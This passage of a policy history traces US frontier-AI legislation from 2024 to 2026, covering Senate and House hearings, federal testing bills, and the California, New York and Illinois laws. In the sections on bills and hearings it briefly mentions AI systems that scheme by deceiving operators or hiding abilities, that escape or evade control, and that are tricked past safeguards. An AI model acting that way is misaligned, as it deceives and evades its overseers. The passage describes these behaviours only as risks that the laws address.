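Two days later, the Romney group, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The bill kept most of the framework's scope but dropped the licence.

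| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Models | Above 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or intended for a listed field | Nearly the same, if users in the United States have access |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice, though testing and security standards apply |
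| Evaluation | Required; leaves open who runs it | Developer runs a test that the office designs |
| Release | Only with a licence | Allowed unless the office prohibits it |
| Overseer | Four options | AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

Under the bill, a developer would send its test results to the office, whose head could then open a review that had to finish within 90 days. If the official found that the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the five risks, the official could prohibit release, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described this process as a "presumption of approval".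 The bill did not use that phrase, but it allowed a developer that heard nothing to go ahead. It also did not expressly forbid release during a review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

The test would measure how much a model increases danger over a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without it. This was the most precise standard in any of these proposals, but the bill did not specify how many safeguards are "sufficient". Saunders had told the subcommittee that users could trick every existing AI system into helping with anything, so a strict reading would block any model with dangerous knowledge. A more lenient reading would let a developer pass by showing that it had tried to prevent misuse.

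The Commerce Department could recommend changes to the compute threshold, but only Congress could make them, by passing another Act. The definition also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer might have argued that the security standards did not apply to a model it had not yet released. Saunders had warned the subcommittee that a foreign government might steal a system before anyone understood that it was dangerous.

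The bill met some of the insiders' requests. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, which would have helped with the recruitment problem that Toner and Mitchell described. Developers would have reported to the government on their tests and security. But the bill had no whistleblower protection or outside auditors, and it let companies run the decisive test themselves. Three months earlier, the witnesses had explained why companies rush such tests. In 2026, the FRONTIER Act included private verifiers similar to the licensed auditors Toner had suggested, though the similarity does not prove that her testimony was the source.

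In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie welcomed the bill on behalf of the advocacy group ARI as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". The reference to misalignment overstates the bill's scope, since officials could consider a model's unwanted behaviour only where it created one of the five risks.

### Why the proposals narrowed

The sponsors gave part of the reason themselves. In April they had written that new rules must not bar new companies or cause the United States to lose its advantage over foreign adversaries. In December, Moran said they had written the bill "after receiving feedback from across the tech industry, government and other stakeholders", and in their summary the sponsors justified the presumption of approval as a way to avoid "unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". Romney said he did not want to hamper American innovation.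 In these statements the senators explained why they wanted an easier path to release, but not who had objected to the licence, or whether they gave it up to win votes or because critics had persuaded them.

Congress never voted on the bill, so there is no voting record to show where senators stood. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a legislative tracker, lists the bill's introduction as its only action. That Congress ended two weeks after the introduction, and Romney retired at the same time. He had called the bill a "starting point for discussion", so its failure to pass is not evidence that senators rejected it.

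Lobbying is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. Harris testified that industry lobbyists in California would persuade legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", making a duty optional, but he was describing state bills, not this one. Federal lobbying reports would not show whether lobbying was the cause either, because companies must disclose which issues they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not what they asked for.

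The November 2024 election may also have influenced the decision to drop the licence. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Romney addressed his bill partly to "the incoming administration", which would have been less likely to support a licence. California's governor had vetoed a frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in September. No sponsor cited the election or the veto as a reason.

In the April letter and the December statements, the sponsors wrote about keeping ahead of adversaries, and none of them argued that AI development was unstoppable. The title of their proposal also changed from mitigating "extreme risks" to preserving "American dominance". This fits the idea of a race with China better than a belief in inevitability, though the sponsors may have chosen the new title because they thought a Republican Congress would like it.

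## Competition with China and the return of a mandatory testing bill, 2025

The Romney group had put American dominance in the title of its bill in December 2024. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee devoted a hearing to competition with China. Republicans had won control of the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas now chaired the committee. He questioned four executives: Altman of OpenAI, Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI developers. No academic or critic of the industry testified. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential".

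### Cruz's fork in the road

Cruz opened by saying that America had to beat China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said it could choose either the "light touch" Congress had taken with the early internet, including a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, or "the command and control policies of Europe". He said the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 percent larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale oil and gas. Afterwards he said that losing the race would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

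The growth figures are weak evidence about licensing AI models. Shale accounts for an unstated part of the gap, and the European Union's AI Act took effect only in 2024, so it cannot have caused a gap that opened over three decades. Cruz's more relevant figure was that European firms receive 6 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of the American share. He said a European Commission report attributed this to regulation. At the same hearing, Smith suggested another cause when he said America's greatest advantage was bringing talented people to the country and giving them access to venture capital.

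Cruz also said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and he called guidance documents approved by industry and regulators "a wolf in sheep's clothing". On that view, even voluntary guidance belongs on the European path, which leaves no position between his two paths for a senator who wants some testing.

He then asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". He cited California's SB 1047 as an example and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". In fact, the legislature had passed the bill and the governor had vetoed it. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that developers need computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules holding back American companies on any of these would push users towards foreign products.

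Tech Policy Press, the website that Hendrix edits, reported this as a rejection of proposals that developers "vet their systems" before release. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI was therefore planning not to vet its own. The transcript supports a narrower reading, in which Altman was calling a government's power to withhold approval disastrous. He told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process, though Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations. But in 2023 Altman had asked for licensing, which requires a government to have the power to withhold approval.

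### The senators who pushed back

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked each witness whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to work out its standards first and a government body to adopt them later. Cantwell defended standards as a way to win the race, comparing them to the shared protocols that let the early internet grow quickly.

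Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, made a similar case, asking whether other countries would write their own rules without consulting the United States if it had none. Smith agreed, saying, "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing." He pointed to privacy law, where Congress never passed a national statute and most large American companies now follow Europe's rules at home because that is more efficient.

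Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, adding that "some policy is good" but that it could easily go too far. Klobuchar got him to agree that rules should depend on risk, a broad principle that committed him to little. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was the most confrontational. He reminded Altman of a recent remark that government should respond to privacy problems as they emerge, and argued that people were already losing out on mortgages and jobs because of biased systems. His AI Civil Rights Act would make companies check their algorithms for discrimination before deploying them.

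Neither these senators nor anyone else at the hearing advocated licensing, the most restrictive remedy proposed in 2023. Schatz said he did not think anybody "even on this side of the dais" was proposing European-style preapproval. Two years earlier, several Democrats on another committee had wanted an agency with roughly that power. The pushback in May 2025 was therefore about whether to have guardrails at all.

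### Altman in 2023 and 2025

In 2023 Altman asked for a licensing agency and said government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks, according to PBS's *Watch live* (2023). In 2025 he told Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that he wanted "one Federal framework that is light touch". In his written statement, he predicted that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term and said it would reach its full potential only if it was safe, but the only safeguards he described were OpenAI's own testing and transparency.

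Altman told Schatz that learning more about "how the world works" had made him "more afraid" of policy going too far. As an example, he said OpenAI's staff joke that each new product is "not available in the EU", because of the long process a model must go through there. He had objected to European rules before. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a Reuters report from 25 May 2023, nine days after Altman asked senators for licensing, that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its regulations were too strict.

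OpenAI's commercial position had also changed since 2023. By May 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company was building data centres under Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment, so a delayed release would have cost it far more. Its rivals were also more capable, so a licence was now less likely to protect its lead and more likely to let one of them catch up.

A third explanation is political. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January and announced Stargate with Altman beside him. A witness who asked Cruz's committee for a licensing agency would not have got one, and would have annoyed the people whose help he wanted with permits and electricity.

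Fear of China fits the evidence less well. The Chinese company DeepSeek had startled investors that January with a cheap and capable model, but Altman told Cruz it was "not a huge deal". He thought American models led the world, though not by "a huge amount of time".

Altman's shift was probably more than a reaction to Cruz's loaded question, because he did not revive the idea of mandatory approval in his later written answers, which were not prompted by Cruz's phrasing. He instead praised OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, as a good model for "a voluntary partnership". Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. Altman did not directly confirm that it did, replying that OpenAI "continues to prioritize" safe and transparent AI. He was more definite about similar pledges made at a 2024 international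 summit in Seoul, saying OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them.

The commercial and political explanations seem the strongest because both fit the timing, but they predict the same behaviour, so the hearing is not enough to tell them apart. Smith moved in the same direction. In September 2023 he had called a licence indispensable for frontier models, but at this hearing he warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels". Near the end, though, he spoke of letting the federal government lead on "pre-release reviews", so he may have objected mainly to having fifty state regulators.

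### The race argument and its premises

The argument that Cruz and several witnesses made can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power.
2. America's lead over China is short.
3. Mandatory approval would slow American developers more than Chinese ones.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than approval would prevent.
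5. Therefore Congress should not require approval.

The first premise overlaps with what Leach called AI nationalism. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which hardly came up at the hearing. Smith mentioned engineered pandemics, but as a use that America should forbid in foreign data centres that buy its chips.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the view that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He does not dispute that countries compete, but says deregulation would deliver the promised security only if it produced a durable lead, removed a real drag on innovation, and left the country safer overall. He thinks it does none of these.

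He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up permanent safeguards for a lead that disappears that quickly. The figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which took them from users' blind ratings of chatbots. Users may not notice differences in skills such as cyberattack or biology, so the real gap could be wider. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, suggested at the hearing that China was two to six months behind on language models but perhaps a couple of years behind on chips.

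The best reply to Abiri uses his figures to reach the opposite conclusion. If the lead is only six months, as Lummis estimated, a three-month approval process uses up half of it. Even a brief lead could matter greatly if it came at the right moment, for instance if the first company to automate AI research could then pull away from everyone else. Someone who expects that has reason to avoid even a short delay. Abiri answers that a race to AGI would push countries to deploy systems they cannot control, and that being first to build such a system is no advantage. The disagreement then depends on how likely loss of control is, and measuring the lead cannot settle that.

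His case on innovation is weaker. He says that good rules reduce uncertainty and that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance. He also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. A review he cites found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. But nobody has yet agreed on what a safe frontier model must do, so AI developers would lack the kind of target that an emissions standard gives carmakers. They would have to wait for officials to work one out before getting approval. Altman's complaint about Europe is evidence that regulation can cause real delays, although he had an interest in making it and gave no figure more precise than "some number of months".

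How much a delay matters also depends on what the race is about. Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 percent of people live in neither China nor the United States. A rule that applies only at release would hurt the United States in that race, because customers might choose a Chinese product in the meantime. It would hurt research less, since a company could keep training models while it waited. Smith also wrote in his statement that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it, and a credible government test might help earn that trust.

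On security, Abiri expects unregulated AI to spread cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. Later it could give small groups the means to make biological weapons, and eventually it could produce AGI that nobody controls. Defenders of the race argument can reply that American restraint would not remove these dangers if Chinese developers released equally capable models. That is true when a Chinese model already matches the American one. But while American companies are ahead, a dangerous ability will probably appear first in one of their models, and testing that model gives everyone else some warning.

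Abiri goes too far in calling every promise of deregulation false. Competition with China is a good reason to oppose an approval process with no deadline, but little reason to oppose a short test. It is also a reason to keep model weights under strict security, because anyone who steals them also gets the lead they provide. In 2023, Amodei asked for both a secure supply chain and strict testing.

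### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Some members talked about losing control of AI, although the title had suggested a repeat of Cruz's hearing.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of an advanced system, and whether the world could face an independent AI if any country, including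 the United States, lost control of one.

Tokuda's question complicates the goal of beating China in AI. If a Chinese system could escape its makers' control and harm Americans, the United States has an interest in making Chinese AI safe as well as in seeing China lose the race. Finishing first would not protect Americans if a U.S. system could also escape. Krishnamoorthi proposed a stricter standard than any senator had in May, and he did so before a committee that exists to compete with China. Seeing AI as a race did not stop him from proposing a strict remedy, though a few members' remarks do not show that the whole committee agreed.

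### The vote on the state moratorium

Cruz had ended his May hearing by asking whether the witnesses would support a "10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman was unsure what the phrase meant but said one light federal approach "sounds great". The other three witnesses broadly agreed. Two weeks later, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. Abiri notes that the moratorium's supporters warned America would otherwise lose to China.

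The Senate could pass that bill by simple majority, but only if each provision concerned the budget. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected to it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. She then decided it was too weak and withdrew her support. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

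His vote is the clearest reason not to read the result as support for AI regulation. He had not changed his mind about state laws, but the compromise had collapsed, and once the provision was certain to fail, senators gained nothing by defending it. Some disliked the threat to their states' broadband money, some wanted to protect child-safety laws, and some would have accepted preemption if Congress had first passed a national standard. The vote does not show how many senators were in each group or what they thought of licensing, which they were not voting on.

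The race argument was not enough to pass a broad moratorium on state rules without a federal law to replace them, so the states remained free to legislate. Supporters had made the argument openly, their party controlled the chamber, and the bill needed only a simple majority.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a mandatory government testing programme. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would impose duties on anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for commercial use. These duties would begin when a developer took steps to start the training run. The bill has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that heavily altered a large open model could have the same duties as the company that built it.

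Each developer would have to take part in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy. On request, it would also have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of its design. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would test how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers:

- loss of control;
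- scheming, meaning that a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding its abilities;
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

The testers would include "red teams", specialists who attack a system as a skilled criminal would, and outside assessors where feasible. A laboratory can test for the first two dangers, at least in part, but the last depends on how millions of people use a product, and no test before release could measure it well. The definition of loss of control is also very broad, since it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes a longer answer than its operator asked for.

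### The bar on deployment and the fine

No one could deploy a covered system commercially without complying with these duties. "Deploy" means making a system available outside the developer's custody, including by open release, so a company could still use an untested model internally. The ban would also apply to foreign developers, which partly answers the race argument, though a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

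The bill does not require a model to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could release the model the next day. The department's power depends on the meaning of "participate", which the bill does not define. If it means submitting the model, the delay might be a few days, but if it means waiting until the tests are finished, officials could hold up a release indefinitely, because the bill sets them no deadline. The Romney group's bill was clearer because it gave officials 90 days for a review and the power to prohibit release. The 2025 bill also sets no later start date for the duty to take part, although the programme might not exist for three months.

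The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that deployed a system for 30 days without complying would owe at least $30 million. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.6 percent of a year's sales, which a firm in a hurry to deploy might be willing to pay. But the bill sets no maximum, whereas the Romney group's bill capped the fine at $1 million a day.

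The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", suggest whether a new agency was needed, and propose ways to monitor computing hardware. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

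### From the framework to the Act

| | Framework, September 2023 | Act, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Overseer | Independent oversight body | Department of Energy |
| Main duty | Register and maintain safety programmes to get a licence | Take part in government testing before deployment |
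| Who tests | The developer, subject to audit | The department, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Defined and tested for |
| Individuals' right to sue | Included | Not included |
| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless renewed |

The Act is narrower than the framework and in some ways weaker, since it no longer requires licensing but leaves it for the Secretary to recommend. It is also much more exact. Ossoff had told the 2023 witnesses that Congress would have to define what it was regulating, and the Act does so with a numerical threshold. It also moves the decisive tests from the company to the government, which addresses a complaint from former OpenAI staff, who testified in 2024 that launch dates drive safety work. Hawley pursued his preferred remedy, lawsuits, in a separate bill with Durbin.

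Choosing the Department of Energy also reduced the problem of expertise that had worried Blumenthal. The department oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and those laboratories already handle frontier models. Altman told the May hearing that OpenAI had given a copy of its model weights to no outside organisation except the national laboratories. But a programme holding the weights of every leading American model would be an obvious target for the thieves Matheny had feared.

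The bill presents testing as a way to give Congress evidence before it chooses permanent rules. That is a sensible response to the objection that nobody knows what a safe model must do. This framing also let the sponsors propose a mandatory programme when even Democrats were disavowing preapproval. The bill does not name China, and it lists competitiveness as only one of several interests at risk.

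Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called the bill sweeping and contrasted it with earlier voluntary commitments. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) was warier, noting that the bill gave the department no new money and arguing that compulsory disclosure backed by fines made it "a de facto regulatory scheme", certain to grow into active regulation. The bill supports the second point by ordering a plan for permanent oversight. The lack of money is the more serious problem, because an underfunded programme would test slowly or badly. Senator Blackburn took up the idea in a later draft of a much larger bill. The contents list published by her office includes sections on an "obligation to participate" and an evaluation programme, with the same headings as the Act's.

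The Senate referred the Act to the Commerce Committee, where its first obstacle was Cruz, who had argued in May that even benign-looking rules would make America lose the AI race. Legisletter's bill tracker page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the referral, although supporters pressed for a vote in 2026.

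## State legislatures, 2024 to 2026

While Congress debated, three states passed laws on frontier models. The first attempt was California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than any of those laws. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat in the state senate, introduced it in February 2024. The final votes that August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to SB 1047's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

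### The duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some models that other developers made by further training a covered one. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

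Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release the model, or use it in-house for ordinary purposes, if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

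The developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's approval, so this was not licensing. If the Attorney General disagreed, he could ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

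### Amendments and arguments

An early draft of the bill came closer to a licence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, describes a Frontier Model Division that would issue safety standards, review developers' certifications and accredit private assessors. Before training a model, a developer would have to determine whether it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability. If it could, it would certify this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury. If not, it would have to adopt safeguards and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

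Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model it has not trained. The committee's staff replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could make the finding, and that most would probably conclude that they could not, and would train under the safeguards. The staff read the text correctly, although the associations were right about testing.

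LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions between May and August. The final version dropped the safety determination, the threat of perjury, the bar on starting a risky training run and the Division. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would replace the Division and approve regulations, including yearly updates to the compute threshold. But some amendments made the bill stricter. The final version required outside audits, which the committee's staff and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, had suggested. The draft had allowed the Attorney General to seek court orders only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text applied that condition to the largest penalties but not to injunctions.

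Bengio supported SB 1047, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, who wanted "legislation with real teeth". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Committee staff answered that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They also quoted Altman's 2023 Senate testimony that testing before release was vital. That testimony had not led to a federal law, but OpenAI later opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress should set the rules.

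Wiener's own case for the bill was more cautious than the extinction statement. He said that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs", and that testing larger ones would be prudent. He also stressed that the bill would create no new duties for most start-ups.

### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

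His main objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large one. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, but the second is a reason to cover fewer uses. The first was partly right, because state officials could have revised the compute threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million cost floor, which was fixed in the statute. The bill would therefore not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. Yet that gap was a strange reason for a veto, since the veto left both large and small models unregulated.

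In his veto message, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The message opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but does not mention lobbying. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), suggests that industry opposition was a motive, though he did not give it as one. The article also reported that he had enlisted leading researchers to help the state, and their work became The California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

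### From reasonable care to transparency

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised. It reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although his own experts had doubts about thresholds based on size.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It has no shutdown requirement, no annual audit, no general duty of reasonable care and no bar on releasing a dangerous model.

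Suppose a company's tests show that its new model could give someone real help in making a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, releasing the model without adequate safeguards would probably have been illegal. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the finding, but the release breaks the law only if the company misleads people about the danger or departs from its own framework. Because its legal exposure depends largely on what it promised, a cautious company has a reason to keep its framework vague.

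Newsom's acceptance of the old threshold suggests that he had objected to the duties attached to it, not the threshold itself. One can reasonably argue for treating the two bills differently, because a threshold that misses some dangerous models matters less in a disclosure law, where publishing a report about one model does not imply that the others are safe.

### New York's registration duty

New York followed much the same path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then repealed and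 replaced the original text. Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's amended RAISE Act no longer includes the bar on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and release reports as identical. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also added a registration requirement, under which large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The office can write further reporting rules. Penalties reach $1 million for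 a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

Under the incident rules, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered a theft in time for the authorities to prevent such harm would not have to report it under this clause. SB 1047 would have required a report once the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

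An audit requirement was also dropped, but accounts differ on when. MultiState writes that legislators had removed it in an earlier amendment, while *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the legislature passed it and that it was then dropped in negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence".

### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly restored the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act has the same thresholds as New York's law (10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue), the same 72-hour deadline and the same gap on stolen weights. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum penalties are also the same, and only the state's Attorney General can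 seek them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the $3 million maximum is 0.6 percent of that revenue.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

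The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including by following its own framework. As with the FRONTIER Act's audit, passing means little if the framework is weak. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The framework must be public, so outsiders could criticise it.

Illinois also has the closest thing to a permit, a registration requirement with a strong sanction. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its owners. It does not make a case for the model's safety, and no official has to agree that the model is safe.

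Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would instead have used disclosure to limit developers' liability. As introduced, it would have shielded a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, including those caused by carelessness, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

### Licences for the assessors

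In September 2026 California adopted laws governing those who check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 813, which lets the Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations must have the designation by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

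Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, proposes a similar voluntary licence for assessors. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five assessors, and Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea. These measures use the language of licensing, but the licences are for assessors, and developers do not have to be assessed.

Such laws could still make later audit mandates work better, since a mandate achieves little without competent auditors. Kalkar and colleagues warn that legislators are acting before anyone has worked out how these organisations should operate. Developers have limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time. Findings about one version of a model also may not hold for the next, which is a problem for annual audits of companies that release models every few months.

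### The state laws compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Registration | None, but an annual compliance statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Disclosure | Safety protocol | Framework and release reports | Framework and release reports | Framework and release reports |
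| Outside audit | Every year | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal if disclosed and within the framework | Legal if disclosed and within the framework | Legal if disclosed and within the framework |
| Highest penalty | 30 percent of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $3 million | $3 million |

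None of these states can refuse permission to release a model because officials think it is too dangerous. California's SB 1047 would have let the state sue to stop a release, but the state would have had the burden of proof.

### Whether talk of catastrophe helped

The four texts address much the same dangers. SB 1047's findings warned of weapons of mass destruction. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, acting criminally without oversight or evading control. Morrison Foerster says California uses the same definition. Wiener kept this language in SB 53 but dropped most of SB 1047's duties, which suggests that the language was not why SB 1047 failed.

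The focus on catastrophe may also have hurt the first bill indirectly. Because the worst dangers were forecasts, Chamber of Progress could call them fiction and Newsom could ask for more evidence. The focus also explains why the bill ignored ordinary high-risk uses, an omission Newsom criticized. But it let Senator Scott Wiener limit the bill to a few rich companies, and majorities in both chambers accepted his case. After the veto, a co-sponsoring group still warned, in a statement published by Wiener's office, that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

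Sponsors in Illinois spoke more about ordinary safety. The Daily Herald reported that State Representative Daniel Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and said government had responded to each "not by banning the technology and not by taking a hands-off approach". Like Booker in the Senate, he assumed AI would arrive and used that as an argument for safeguards. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*).

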